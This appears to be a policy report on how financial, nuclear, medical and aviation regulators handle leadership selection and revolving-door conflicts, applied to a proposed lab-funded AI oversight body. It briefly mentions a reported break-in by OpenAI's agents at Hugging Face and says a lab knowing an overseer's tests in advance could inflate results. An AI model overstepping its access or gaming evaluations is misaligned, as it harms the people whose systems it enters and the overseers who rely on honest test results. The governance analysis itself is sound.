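| Chief executive | At the SEC | At FINRA | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Schapiro | Commissioner, 1988–1994 | 2007–2009, after a decade at its predecessor | Chair of the SEC, 2009–2012 |
| Richard Ketchum | Head of market regulation until 1991 | 2009–2016 | Retired from the post |
| Robert Cook | Head of trading and markets, 2010–2013 | From 2016 | Still in post in March 2026 |

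Ketchum had also briefly been the top lawyer for Citigroup's investment bank, and Cook had been a partner at a law firm that represents financial companies. This mix of government and industry experience suits the job fairly well, since the head of FINRA needs the SEC's approval for new rules and has to understand the firms FINRA oversees.

Schapiro's return to the SEC was more awkward. FINRA paid her roughly $9 million when she left, most of it retirement benefits she had already earned. Such benefits don't trigger the federal rule on special payments to departing employees. But she went straight from running a body that brokers fund to leading the agency that supervises it, just as investors were learning that FINRA had missed two enormous frauds.

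### How FINRA missed Stanford and Madoff

Allen Stanford's companies sold investors certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, with implausibly high and steady returns. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings that the certificates might be fraudulent. In one of these warnings, a five-page letter sent in July 2005, the SEC's Fort Worth office explained why the bank's supposed investment strategy couldn't have produced such returns.

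Staff in Dallas cut an investigation short because they weren't sure the offshore certificates counted as "securities" under federal law. Stanford's firm got a $10,000 fine over its advertising. FINRA didn't open a fraud investigation until January 2008, and the Dallas office didn't send the SEC's letter to senior management in Washington until that December. Stanford's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in late 2004 and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

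In 2005 Schapiro ran regulation at FINRA's predecessor. Few people in the industry knew the SEC better, yet a detailed warning from the SEC sat in a regional office for more than three years. Her connections could help only with problems she heard about, and her staff had no rule for reporting serious allegations to the organization's leaders.

Bernard Madoff's fraud was harder to find. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. But he ran the fraud through a separate investment advisory business, on a different floor with different bank accounts, and FINRA had no power to enforce the law governing investment advisers. After the SEC made him register as an adviser in 2006, he filed details of that business in a database that FINRA operated. But FINRA's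 examiners had no direct access to those entries, and his firm kept telling them it had no customer accounts.

These details come from a review that FINRA's board ordered in April 2009. The review committee consisted of FINRA's public governors, the committee's lawyers interviewed only current staff, and the board didn't ask it to comment on individuals. One of the committee's main recommendations was that Congress should give FINRA more power. That recommendation suited FINRA, but the committee also criticised the organisation's "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms. Ketchum, by then chief executive, promised to learn from the findings.

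A government agency wouldn't necessarily have done better. The SEC's examiners looked at Madoff and also missed the fraud, and a review for the SEC (2009) concluded that they would probably have caught it with trading data from an independent source. An AI overseer that relied on a lab's own test results would have the same weakness, whoever led it.

FINRA now emphasizes reducing the burden on its members. In March 2026 its CEO, Robert Cook, told an industry conference that FINRA had cut one kind of request for trading records by 50% and another by 70%, according to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'* (2026). These cuts may be harmless if FINRA can get the same data elsewhere.

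### Limits on accountants at the PCAOB

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations. When it was founded, many of the people who understood auditing had spent their careers at a few large firms, and AI overseers now face the same problem.

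The law allows accountants onto the board but prevents them from controlling it. Exactly two of the five members must be current or former certified public accountants, according to the text published by PolicyRisk. If one of them is the chair, he or she can't have practised in the five years before joining the board. All members work full-time, can't hold another job, and can't take money from an audit firm, apart from a fixed pension under an ordinary retirement scheme.

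The five-year rule applies only to an accountant who becomes chair. The other accountant on the board could have left an audit firm last month, and so could a chair who had been the firm's lawyer or lobbyist and had never qualified as an accountant. To exclude either person, the SEC would have to rely on the law's vaguer demand for "a demonstrated commitment to the interests of investors and the public".

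Most of the board's money comes from a fee on public companies, brokers and dealers, rather than from audit firms. Public companies will pay $280.3 million of the $306 million fee for 2026, according to the SEC (2026). An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore can't respond by withholding the board's main funding. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which gives it a great deal of influence over the board.

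### William Webster's 18 days

The law gave the SEC 90 days to appoint the first board. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, reconstructs what happened from interviews and thousands of internal documents.

Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, wanted someone of great stature whom all five commissioners would support. His first choice was Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Volcker declined in early September, partly because a rule that protected the board's independence made the post full-time, which would have forced him to give up outside interests.

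The commissioners turned to John Biggs, who ran TIAA-CREF, a large pension fund. By 24 September three of the five supported him. On 1 October a newspaper reported that he had agreed to take the job. Some commissioners felt that the article made their votes irrelevant and suspected Biggs of being behind it, and Biggs lost his majority.

The leak may not have been the only reason Biggs was sidelined. Many of his supporters expected him to be tougher on the accounting industry, according to UPI's *Webster resigns as U.S. accounting monitor* (2002). The SEC Historical Society says some Republican lawmakers also played a part.

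Pitt had meanwhile contacted William Webster, a former federal judge who had led the FBI and the CIA. Webster was 78 and well regarded but had limited accounting experience (CNN/Money, 2002). The SEC's two Democratic commissioners thought he lacked the financial expertise to run the board.

On 15 October Webster told Pitt and two senior SEC staff that he had chaired the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a small company close to failing. An audit committee is the group of directors who deal with a company's outside auditor. Webster asked the officials to check the SEC's records for problems. The SEC's chief accountant had his secretary check for investigations of the company. There was one, but it concerned an officer of the company and seemed likely to close, so the chief accountant sent word that there was no problem. Nobody told the general counsel, who was responsible for vetting the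 candidates.

On the morning of the vote, 25 October, the chief accountant's staff discovered that U.S. Technologies had dismissed its auditor in August 2001, a month after the auditor reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The company said the auditor's work was too expensive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Webster Resigns Accounting Board Post*. Webster's distinguished career had made officials less careful about checking him. The chief accountant decided that the auditor's dismissal didn't affect Webster's suitability and kept it from Pitt and the other commissioners. His reasons included Webster's stature, his five Senate confirmations for other posts, and the fuller checks due after the appointment.

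A few hours later, the commissioners approved Webster by three votes to two. Harvey Goldschmid voted against the entire board to protest what he called an "inept and seriously flawed process". The New York Times reported the U.S. Technologies story within a week. Pitt announced his resignation on 5 November, followed by the chief accountant on 8 November and Webster on 12 November. Webster blamed "a kind of 'perfect storm'" in his resignation letter, quoted in PBS's *Webster Steps Down From Accounting Oversight Board* (2002).

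The Los Angeles Times wrote that Webster had told Pitt about the company's controversies, but GAO found no evidence that Pitt knew anything before the vote except that Webster had chaired the audit committee of a failing company. I find GAO's account more convincing because it rests on far more evidence, though GAO also thought the SEC should have looked much harder.

No one established that Webster had done anything wrong, and GAO didn't investigate whether he had. But the SEC had chosen him to restore trust in audits, and the doubts about him concerned an audit. The same history would probably have mattered much less at the FBI. Biggs might have faced similar questions, since he had served on McDonnell Douglas's audit committee when the company settled with the SEC over accounting irregularities.

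The selection process was poor even apart from Webster. The SEC received about 450 nominations and applications (SEC, 2002) but never agreed on criteria beyond the broad ones in the law. One commissioner wanted a board focused on law enforcement, another wanted a majority of reformers, and the chief accountant wanted a balance of professions. The general counsel met 17 of the roughly 25 people the commissioners interviewed, but his colleagues scheduled no meetings for him with three of the five appointees. GAO recommended that the SEC agree on criteria and finish background checks before voting.

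The PCAOB survived because Congress had already given it its powers and four other members were in place. William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, became chairman in 2003.

### The KPMG leak

The limits on board members did not prevent the PCAOB's worst revolving-door scandal, which involved its inspectors. In 2013, the board inspected audits by KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, and nearly half were deficient, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*.

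In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor. On his last day at the PCAOB, he took confidential inspection documents. After he started at KPMG, he asked Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, for more. The SEC alleged in its order that she sent them while seeking a job at KPMG. She later joined him there. In 2016 and 2017 a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, who was also looking for a job at KPMG, leaked plans for upcoming inspections of the firm.

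The inspection plans were valuable because inspectors look at only a sample of a firm's audits. If KPMG knew which ones they would choose, it could get better inspection results by improving only those files, even if its audits were no better overall. An AI lab that knew an overseer's tests in advance could improve its results in much the same way.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle charges that it had altered past audit work after receiving the stolen information and that its staff had cheated on training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. Wada received nine months in prison and Middendorf a year and a day, according to Debevoise (2019). A federal appeals court later undermined the basis for convictions like these when it ruled, in a case about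 leaked Medicare plans, that such confidential government information was not "property" under the fraud laws.

The PCAOB (2022) also fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. It was the largest penalty the board had imposed on an individual in a settled case, but a senior partner at a firm like KPMG could probably afford it easily.

James Doty, a former general counsel of the SEC, chaired the board at the time of the leak. His legal background was excellent, and nobody has suggested that he was involved. But protecting the inspection plans depended on who could download files and whether staff had to report talks with prospective employers. The leak also differs from the leniency that most studies of the revolving door try to measure, because an inspector could have been strict in every inspection and still done serious damage by sending one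 list to a future employer.

### The PCAOB in 2026

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from political pressure by letting the SEC remove board members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and SEC chairs have since replaced the board's leaders repeatedly. Jay Clayton, who now heads the Super Intelligence Force, replaced the entire board in late 2017 as SEC chair. His successor, Gary Gensler, removed the chairman Clayton had chosen in 2021. Paul Atkins pushed out the board's next chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*).

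In January 2026 the SEC under Atkins named four new members to the PCAOB. Two of the people they replaced had time left in their terms, one until October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at the audit firm EY and was the lead partner for several of its largest clients. He retired in 2019, so he satisfies the five-year rule. That rule is based on how recently someone practised, not for how long, though a 40-year career may shape someone's outlook more than a recent two-year job.

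There is no evidence that Logothetis has favoured EY. He has asked for comments on which parts of a new quality-control standard are unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026), but any resulting change would affect every audit firm. Enforcement actions fell in 2025, before he arrived.

The board's independence from the SEC seems a bigger concern. The SEC approved a 2026 budget for the board that was 9.4% smaller than the year before, and cut the board chair's pay by 52%. Atkins has called the board's fee "a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board into the SEC, but the proposal didn't become law. On 10 November 2026 the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit", according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means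 For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

Government supervision gives the PCAOB much of its authority over auditors, but also lets each new administration change its leaders and priorities. An AI overseer under similar supervision would probably have the same problem, especially if presidents disagreed about how tightly to control AI labs.

### INPO and Admiral Wilkinson

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their nuclear plants. The companies fund INPO through membership dues and its board consists largely of their executives, so on paper it looks even less independent than FINRA.

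Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral. He had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, and later of the nuclear-powered cruiser Long Beach. Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's reactor programme, had picked him for the Nautilus. The Naval Submarine League's account of that choice mentions Wilkinson's combat record, leadership and legendary skill at poker.

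A former officer of the USS Long Beach, writing for the American Nuclear Society, recalled that Wilkinson was reluctant to lead INPO at first. He credited Wilkinson's "dogged insistence on excellence" with vast improvements at American reactors. This admirer's tribute doesn't separate Wilkinson's contribution from everyone else's, but his background probably helped. Wilkinson had been responsible for running reactors in a Navy programme known for strict training and procedures. Many plant managers and operators had learned their trade in the same programme, so they had reason to respect his judgement.

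He also hadn't needed to work for an electricity company to learn about reactors. The Navy had trained many people who understood the technology but had no ties to the firms INPO would evaluate. Frontier AI has no comparable group of experts outside the labs.

### Why plants took INPO's ratings seriously

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other companies to visit each plant, and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, and it keeps the ratings from the public. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* still credits self-regulation with a "surprising success" in the years after the Three Mile Island accident. The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin every company in it.

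Several kinds of pressure made a bad rating hard to ignore:

- INPO tells the companies' chief executives how their plants did in front of one another, at a private meeting. An executive whose plant is near the bottom has to sit among the people whose businesses it endangers.
- The companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account in its premiums.
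- Under federal law, if an accident costs more than one operator's liability insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's nuclear regulator, can shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on the last of these. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and within months its two top executives were leaving. Peer pressure hadn't made them fix the plant, but it helped to remove them once the government had acted.

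It is hard to know how much credit INPO deserves for the industry's better record. The NRC also became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and companies had strong financial reasons to avoid another accident. INPO and the NRC both missed a large hole that leaking acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers there found in 2002.

Secrecy is a further drawback. Plant staff may speak more openly to evaluators if their words won't be made public, but the public then has to trust that the industry is acting on what it learns. That trust is easier to give when a government regulator also inspects the plants.

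### What SAFA would lack

The table compares the sources of authority in the three cases with the reported plan for SAFA.

| | FINRA | PCAOB | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm stay out? | No | Not if it audits public companies | Hardly; its insurance depends on membership | Apparently yes |
| Who pays? | Thousands of brokerage firms | Mostly public companies | Electricity companies | Probably the labs |
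| Who can punish a firm? | FINRA, then the SEC | The PCAOB, then the SEC | The NRC; the insurer can charge more | Nobody named so far |
| Who picks the head? | FINRA's board | The SEC | INPO's board | Apparently the labs |

SAFA would have almost none of the support that made these leaders effective. It could also depend more heavily on individual funders than FINRA does. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split its costs equally, each would provide a third of the budget, and a chief executive who angered one of them could lose that money. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel a firm without much effect on its finances.

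INPO is a weaker model for AI than its comparatively small membership and lack of legal power might suggest. When it started, most American electricity companies had their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they could share what they knew about safety without helping a rival. AI labs compete directly for customers and researchers, and information about a model's weaknesses could be commercially useful. 李 reported that some people in the industry also fear SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-source developers.

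An accident at one lab may still hurt the others to some extent, because it can bring tighter rules for all of them. 李 wrote that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, had made the need for common standards more urgent. But no insurer appears to link a lab's premiums to an outside safety rating, and the labs have no agreement to pay for each other's accidents. A lab could also decide that a rival's disaster would help it win customers.

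The labs' list of candidates recalls the PCAOB's early troubles. Condoleezza Rice, whom they considered for chair, has the public stature Pitt wanted but no known background in testing AI models. That wouldn't rule her out, but she would need strong technical colleagues, and her investments and directorships would still need to be checked, whatever her reputation. The names have also leaked early, as Biggs's did. According to 李's sources, the labs had not formally approached some of the candidates, and it was unclear whether all of them were still being considered.

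Like the labs, the electricity companies set out to create their own body, but their regulator already had inspectors and could close their plants.

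## How do government regulators in other industries handle moves to and from the firms?

American regulators mostly reserve special bans on taking industry jobs for examiners and inspectors. Agency heads usually face only the general federal limits on contacting former colleagues, so a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can join a drug company's board within months. The European Union can be stricter with agency heads. Its banking agency can forbid its own head from taking a job, though it adopted clear criteria for such bans only after its executive director had left to run a lobby group for banks.

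### Medicines

The FDA decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Its ethics rules bar employees who must disclose their finances, along with their spouses and young children, from owning significant holdings in drug and device makers. The FDA has no similar ban on employees working for those companies after they leave the agency.

Scott Gottlieb had invested in health companies and advised drug makers before he became FDA commissioner in 2017. He left in April 2019 and joined Pfizer's board that June. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him to resign from the board, but he stayed. For a year, federal law barred him from asking the FDA for anything on Pfizer's behalf, but he could still advise the company privately.

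Stephen Hahn, the next confirmed commissioner, left in January 2021 and within six months had joined Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. The FDA had authorised Moderna's Covid vaccine while he was in charge, though the vaccine had done so well in a large trial that any commissioner would probably have authorised it. There is no evidence that Gottlieb or Hahn did a future employer a favour, but both moved quickly enough to make people wonder whether they had.

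Robert Califf accepted a much tighter limit on his later employment. He had run a research institute at Duke University that did a lot of work for drug companies, led the FDA for about a year, and then worked for Alphabet's health businesses. When President Biden nominated him to lead the FDA again, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a commitment about his next job. In January 2022 Califf agreed that for four years after leaving government he would not seek a job with, or payment from, any drug or device company he had dealt with as commissioner. The Senate confirmed him by only 50 votes to 46, so Warren had some bargaining power.

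He left in January 2025, so the promise lasts until January 2029. Senators could criticise him for breaking it but could not fine him, and it doesn't bind his successors. Such a promise also depends on a Senate vote, and CAISI's directors have taken office without one.

The FDA's lack of a job ban also matters for officials below the top ranks. Curtis Wright, who led the agency's medical review of the painkiller OxyContin before its approval in 1995, later joined Purdue Pharma, the drug's maker.

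### Aviation

The FAA restricts its inspectors because of a scandal at Southwest Airlines. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying 46 aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks. The airline's main contact with the agency was a former FAA inspector who had worked in the same office. Southwest later agreed to pay a $7.5 million penalty.

Since 2011, an airline has had to wait two years before a former FAA inspector who oversaw it can represent it to the agency. The rule binds the airline, which the FAA can punish much more easily than it can a former inspector. But the airline can hire the inspector immediately for work inside the company.

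The inspector rule doesn't apply to the FAA's administrators, several of whom have had close ties to airlines. Michael Huerta left the agency in January 2018 and joined the board of Delta Air Lines the same year. Stephen Dickson spent 27 years at Delta, where he ran flight operations, before he became administrator in August 2019. Billy Nolen, who followed Dickson as acting administrator, went to Archer Aviation in 2023 while it was seeking FAA approval for an electric air taxi.

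Many Senate Democrats opposed Dickson. A Delta pilot had accused the airline of sending her for a psychiatric evaluation after she raised safety concerns with its managers, including Dickson. A Labor Department judge later ruled in her favour.

At the FAA, Dickson had to decide when Boeing's 737 MAX could fly again after two crashes that killed 346 people. He told Boeing its schedule for returning the plane to service was unrealistic, and flew the plane himself before the agency cleared it in November 2020. This suggests that an airline executive can stand up to a manufacturer. It provides less evidence about how he would have treated Delta, which had no 737 MAX aircraft at the time.

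The inquiries into the 737 MAX focused mainly on the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf, rather than on people moving between the agency and the firms. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme and paid their salaries, while the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen staff. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee said Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest, and found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

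In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

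Huerta was administrator when the FAA certified the plane in 2017, but his later job at Delta doesn't explain why his staff didn't get this information, and a cooling-off period for administrators would not have helped. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

### American bank examiners

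Congress was stricter with bank examiners. Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), a senior examiner may not accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of a bank she supervised until a year after she leaves her agency. The general federal law would let her advise the bank behind the scenes, but this one does not.

The ban seems to have been a response to events at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Riggs had hired a former examiner who then influenced his old colleagues' examinations of the bank, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions*, which says the law "may reflect" Congress's reaction to this. Credit union regulators adopted their own version as the "Riggs Bank Rule", CU Times' *Riggs Bank Rule Effective Dec. 17* (2005) reported.

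The ban covers fewer people than its name suggests. Under the agencies' joint rule, published in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), an authorised examiner counts as senior only if:

- she has continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank
- that bank takes up a substantial part of her work
- the work requires her to deal routinely with people at the bank or its affiliates.

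She must also have held that role for at least two months of her last year at the agency. Someone who led a detailed review of a bank's computer systems, but not its overall supervision, can join the bank the day after she leaves the agency. So can someone who divides her time among many banks and spends little of it on any one. The agencies reasoned that these examiners were unlikely to form the close relationship with one bank that worried Congress.

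Suppose an examiner supervises a bank from May to October 2025 and leaves her agency on 1 January 2026. She can't work for the bank or its parent company until 2 January 2027. But she could immediately join another company that the same parent owns. She could also join a consulting firm that advises the bank, as long as she doesn't take part in that work.

In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and assigned him to work for a bank he had supervised, although he was still under a one-year ban on such work. He also obtained confidential documents about that bank from a former colleague. Goldman paid New York State $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve $36 million in 2016. The ban clearly covered his work for the bank, but it depended on Goldman to keep him off the account.

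If an examiner breaks the ban, her former agency must seek a fine of up to $250,000, an order that keeps her out of banking for up to five years, or both. The head of the agency can waive the ban if doing so wouldn't affect the integrity of its supervision. When the agencies proposed the rule, only one individual and a bank trade association commented, and the association endorsed it without asking for changes. That may mean banks didn't expect the rule to burden them much.

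The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the Federal Reserve's version of the rule in August 2026. That summer it also still contained the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version, *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners*.

If copied directly for AI testing, this wording would probably not cover most of CAISI's evaluators, because they may test models from several labs in a year without leading the supervision of any one lab.

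### Adam Farkas and the European Banking Authority

The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps write the rules for EU banks and tests whether those banks could survive a crisis. Adam Farkas ran it day to day as executive director from 2011. In April 2019 a recruitment firm approached him about leading the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and lobbies the EBA.

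The European Ombudsman found that Farkas interviewed for the job from May to July while continuing all his EBA work, including work on how the EU should apply new international standards for bank capital. He also attended an AFME event and agreed to circulate some of AFME's position papers inside the EBA, although the EBA said no further emails about them followed. AFME offered him the job on 29 July, and he told the EBA's chair three days later.

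The EBA's board considered forbidding the move but decided restrictions would be enough. Farkas could not lobby the EBA or contact its staff professionally for two years. For 18 months after leaving, he could not help AFME or its members on subjects he had worked on in his last three years. He also spent his final three months at the EBA on paid leave. These restrictions were tougher than the usual one-year lobbying ban. But the European Commission had argued for a stricter approach, and the European Parliament asked the EBA to reconsider.

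In May 2020 the Ombudsman ruled that the EBA should have blocked the job. If this move didn't justify a prohibition, she wrote, "no move would". She gave three main reasons:

- Farkas could not forget confidential information, even if he tried not to use it.
- Nobody could check whether he was privately advising AFME's staff on how to lobby.
- His contacts were so good that they would probably still be useful when the restrictions ended.

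The EBA had cited his right to work. Change Finance, the coalition of campaign groups that complained, replied that a ban on one problematic job would have left him free to take others. That seems right, but the Ombudsman's point about contacts also applies to a two-year ban, since many of his contacts would last longer than that.

The Ombudsman also criticised the EBA for not cutting off his access to confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks after he gave notice. He was on leave for about three of those weeks, and stopped doing policy work when he returned.

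By then the EBA could no longer withdraw its permission for the AFME job. But in May 2020 it stopped Farkas from joining the board of TheCityUK, another financial lobby group, until February 2021.

### The EBA's new policy

The EBA accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and published criteria for future cases in its *Complaint 2168/2019/KR* (2020). A departing chair or executive director can now expect a ban of 12 to 24 months on joining a bank or a group that lobbies the EBA. Directors below them can usually expect 6 to 12 months. A ban normally lasts no more than half as long as the person worked at the agency, so someone who stayed for a year would wait six months at most.

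Staff must also tell their manager about job negotiations that could cast doubt on their independence. Once the EBA knows that someone is leaving for a job that might create a conflict, it suspends her access to confidential information while it considers the case. Unlike the European Central Bank, the EBA can't compensate staff it bars from taking a job. This could make it reluctant to impose a long ban, particularly on someone without savings.

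The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2020, confident that the policy would help. Change Finance still worried that the agency might put an official's right to work first, according to the Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*.

Few cases have tested who was right. According to EBA figures, departing staff notified the agency of 67 planned activities between 2020 and 2025. Thirteen were in the private sector, and only one of those 13 people was a director or higher. The public record has also shrunk. The EBA website used to list Farkas among its former senior staff, but by September 2026 it named only one person, who left in 2024.

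The policy mainly covers people who leave, but the agency also recruits from banks. José Manuel Campa, the EBA chair who signed its reply to the Ombudsman, had been head of regulatory affairs at the Spanish bank Santander, according to A&O Shearman's *José Manuel Campa Takes on New Role as European Banking Authority Chairperson*. He announced in 2025 that he would leave the EBA in January 2026 for family reasons (EBA (2025)).

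### European rules in 2026

Since 11 January 2026, EU law has also required minimum cooling-off periods at national bank supervisors. Staff must wait at least six months before joining a bank they supervised directly, and the authority's top executives must wait at least 12 months. The text published by the Council of the EU entitles both groups to compensation. A country can allow a three-month wait for staff if a longer one would make it too hard to hire skilled people or would violate their rights.

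Even a top executive may have to wait only three months before joining a lobby group. That minimum is surprisingly short after the Farkas case, although authorities can impose a longer wait where national law allows it. The period starts when an official stops supervising the bank, so they can serve part of it in another job at the authority.

Under the EBA's *Guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2026), which took effect in August, national supervisors should consider an official's seniority, access to secrets and whether the new employer advertised the job openly. Officials should report a job offer before they accept it. Farkas reported his within three days, so this deadline alone would not have revealed the months of interviews before the offer. The guidelines also let supervisors ask recruits about recent jobs at banks, but don't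 require them to.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with 'revolving door' cases* (April 2026) reviewed practice at 15 agencies, including those for medicines and aviation. Her staff inspected 34 cases in which former employees wanted to take up new work, about half of them in the private sector. The agencies had refused only one. These figures suggest that refusals are rare, though the cases were a sample and many of the jobs may have been harmless.

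Only four of the 15 agencies had rules for checking whether people obeyed their restrictions. The food safety agency searches for former senior staff online and sends them reminders every six months. The medicines agency sometimes forbids all direct contact with its staff about work. This is easier to police than a ban on lobbying because nobody has to decide what counts as lobbying.

### Tom Wheeler and Gary Gensler

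Some regulators have been tougher on their old industry than critics expected. Tom Wheeler had led the main American lobby groups for cable television and mobile phone companies before he became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in 2013. Two years later, the commission required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Despite strong opposition from cable and phone companies, it also classed broadband as a service it could regulate much like the telephone network.

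Gary Gensler spent 18 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs before joining the Treasury. In 2000, as a Treasury official, he supported a law that left unregulated most of the market for swaps, a type of financial contract. Senator Bernie Sanders held up his 2009 nomination to lead the Commodity Futures Trading Commission because of his support for that law. As chairman, Gensler pushed through rules that brought much of the swaps market under supervision, and his agency fined banks hundreds of millions of dollars for manipulating a key interest rate.

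The cases of Wheeler and Gensler show that an industry career doesn't always make someone a lenient regulator, but they don't show how often it does. Even if only one in five regulators from industry were strict, 20 appointments would produce about four like them, and we would remember those four because they were surprising.

Their toughness may also have had other causes. Wheeler's first proposal, in 2014, would have allowed some companies to pay for faster delivery of their traffic. He changed course after millions of people's comments and a public appeal from President Obama. In Gensler's case, a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis required his agency to write many of the new rules. We don't know whether a chairman with no industry background would have been even stricter.

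Time away from the industry may also have helped. Wheeler had left the mobile phone lobby nine years before he joined the commission, and Gensler had left Goldman about 12 years before he took over his agency. Few candidates for an AI overseer could have been away from frontier AI for that long, since OpenAI was founded only in 2015.

Critics of the revolving door often cite Meredith Attwell Baker, a member of the same communications commission. She voted in January 2011 to let the cable company Comcast take control of NBCUniversal, and announced four months later that she was going to work for NBCUniversal. She said she had not discussed a job before the vote, and no one has shown otherwise. Neither her case nor Wheeler's can establish how most commissioners behave.

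### The restrictions compared

| Who | Restriction | Length | Who enforces it | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of the FDA, FAA and similar US agencies | May not ask their former agency for official action on someone else's behalf | One year; longer for some matters | Justice Department | They can join a company at once and advise it privately |
| Robert Califf, under his own promise | Won't seek work or pay from drug and device companies he dealt with | Four years, to January 2029 | Nobody | Doesn't bind other commissioners |
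| FAA inspectors | An airline they oversaw may not use them as its representative to the agency | Two years | FAA, against the airline | They can do other work for the airline |
| Senior US bank examiners | May not accept pay from a bank they supervised or its parent | One year | Their former agency | Misses sister companies and many examiners |
| EBA chair and executive director | The agency can forbid jobs at banks and lobby groups | Usually 12–24 months | EBA's Board of Supervisors | Case by case; no compensation |
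| EU national bank supervisors | May not join banks they supervised or groups that lobby the authority | At least 6 months for staff and 12 for top executives; 3 for lobby groups | National authorities | Short wait for lobby groups; some staff can get a shorter wait for banks |

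## Which safeguards would suit an AI body, and what would each cost?

An AI body that depends on the labs for money most needs to protect its head's job and budget, because the labs could threaten both from her first day. Rules about her shares and her next employer matter too, but a private body would struggle to enforce some of them. Federal ethics law already covers CAISI's director, who probably has more to fear from politicians than from the labs.

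### Choosing the head

If the labs pick the head, they can choose someone they expect to go easy on them, and officials who want the job have a reason to please the labs beforehand. An independent nominating committee with published criteria would make both less likely.

The body should publish its selection criteria before anyone suggests names. "Can explain how a safety test might miss a dangerous ability" is a useful criterion because a committee can check it in an interview. "Commands wide respect" is much less useful, and would have favoured William Webster. The committee could consist of five people who take no money from any lab. It would interview candidates, finish the background checks and send two names to the board. The labs could comment on the names but not veto them.

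The labs behind SAFA would have to give up the choice of its head voluntarily. They could ask five outside organisations, such as a scientific academy and a consumer group, to pick one committee member each. The search would probably take months, which is awkward for labs that hope to launch by early 2027. Some candidates might also withdraw if their names leaked. An interim head could start sooner, but she shouldn't be eligible for the permanent job, or she would have a reason to please whoever makes the appointment.

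### The board

A board whose majority has no industry ties can stop the labs from using the head's pay or dismissal to influence her decisions. The charter's definition of "industry ties" has to cover more than the labs themselves, because Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. It could include anyone who in the past three years has worked for, owned shares in, or received a grant or contract from a lab, one of its large investors or its main chip supplier.

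Members can also acquire ties after they join. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention worries about "composition drift" at FINRA, where changing conflicts of interest among public representatives can lead the board away from public priorities. An AI body could check its members every year and remove anyone who no longer qualified.

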